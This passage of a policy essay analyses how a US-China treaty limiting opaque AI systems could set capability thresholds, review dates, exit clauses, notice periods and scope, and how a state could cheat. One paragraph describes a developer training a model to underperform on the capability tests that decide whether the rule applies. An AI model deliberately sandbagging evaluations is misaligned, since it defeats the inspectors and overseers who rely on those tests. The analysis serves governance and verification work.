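A rule that covered every AI system would be an unnecessary burden, since states don't need a treaty to inspect simple tools such as spelling checkers. Redwood Research would apply its reporting scheme to general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. The scheme would include prototypes that companies use only internally. This matters for a treaty because a state could otherwise avoid the rule by keeping its best opaque system in the laboratory.

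Suppose a treaty taxed only models less than six months behind the best public ones. If China were seven months behind, it could build opaque systems without breaking the agreement until it narrowed the gap to six months, while the United States would have to accept the legibility tax on all its leading models. Each state would need its own threshold, such as six months behind its own best model. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, each state could then build opaque models with up to about a third of the effective compute of its frontier systems.

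Capability thresholds also give a state a reason to make a strong model look weak. A developer could train a model to do badly on the tests that determine whether the rule covers it, so inspectors would need another way to estimate its strength, such as the compute used to train it.

Negotiators could also limit the rule to some uses, such as military planning and AI research. If those uses take up a tenth of a state's AI compute, a tax of 3 would raise its total compute needs by 20% instead of tripling them. The United States would save more than China because it has more opaque systems in use that it would otherwise have to replace. But the limit would not reduce the reward for cheating in military planning, where cheating may matter most.

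### Setting review dates and exits

Finke recommends an initial term of five years for an agreement to cap training compute. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members did not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier on four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it.

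Five years is a long time for a legibility agreement, because at tenfold yearly growth effective compute would increase 100,000-fold, and the tax might go from almost nothing to a factor of 10 in a single year. Negotiators could tie reviews to the size of the tax, for instance by meeting whenever the best estimate of *k* passed 2, well below 3.8, the overtaking point for a seven-month lead. But a state that discovered a better opaque design would have good reason not to report it.

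Finke grades several conditions for ending the agreement. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it is weak evidence that AI has become safe, and developers who expect the agreement to lapse can spend its last months preparing to race. Progress in safety research is a more accurate sign that the danger has fallen, but the two sides might disagree about how much progress is enough. Finke expects that the further the leader is ahead of the next state, the more willing the signatories will be to accept a condition that is accurate but harder to verify, assuming the leader cares mainly about reducing risk.

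A joint international AI project is another possible exit condition. If the limits ended only when both states joined, either could keep them in force by staying out. China, as the laggard, could then hold back the United States indefinitely, so American negotiators would probably refuse this condition.

Easy withdrawal reassures a state that fears being trapped, but it also makes the other side's promise less reliable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date and let either side leave if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. The United States left in 2002, citing the need to defend itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. North Korea used a similar clause to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, but many members don't accept the withdrawal as valid. Finke would omit such a clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier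 AI.

Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long. A legibility agreement would need a longer period if new opaque systems took nine months to build, as in the earlier example. Suppose China secretly starts building one, gives four months' notice five months later, and finishes as the notice runs out. If the agreement lets the United States start building on the day it receives the notice, it finishes five months after China, just within the six months it takes for China's advantage to become decisive. If the United States has to wait until the notice runs out, it finishes nine months after China, which is too late. The exit clause should therefore release the other side as soon as one side gives notice.

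Ending the limits in stages would reduce the jump in capability when the agreement lapses. If both states removed a tax of 10 in four equal steps over a year, effective compute would rise about threefold every three months. If they removed it all at once, effective compute would rise 18-fold in the first three months. A depth ceiling would be easy to raise gradually, though nobody knows how much of the tax each increase would remove. Gradual relaxation favours the state that is less ready to use opaque designs, because it gives that state time to learn how to use them.

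### Terms that conflict

A narrower rule leaves a cheater with less to hide. Under a broad rule with a tax of 3, a state must move more than a third of its compute to a secret site before cheating gives it a better system. If the rule covers only military planning and AI research, the state can lawfully train a large opaque model for its banks and hospitals, then secretly use it to design weapons or better algorithms. Inspectors would have to monitor what the state asks the model to do, which is much harder than checking how the state built it. A narrow rule might persuade both governments to sign because it lowers the tax, but it would give each less reason to trust the other afterwards.

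Allowing some opaque research could also help inspectors catch cheating in time. If both states kept their designs up to date, each might be able to build an opaque system in four months instead of nine. With a decisive advantage still taking six months, the compliant state would have to respond within six months of the start of cheating, as before. But the cheater's system would be finished after four months, so inspectors would have a chance to notice it in use before that deadline. Banning the research makes it harder for a cheater to begin but removes this chance of detection.

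The United States and China could confine permitted opaque research to a jointly monitored site with a fixed number of chips. That would give them a shared estimate of *k* for reviews and compensation, and keep both ready to respond to cheating. It would also show China methods that American companies now keep secret, so the United States might agree only if it expected China to discover those methods soon anyway.
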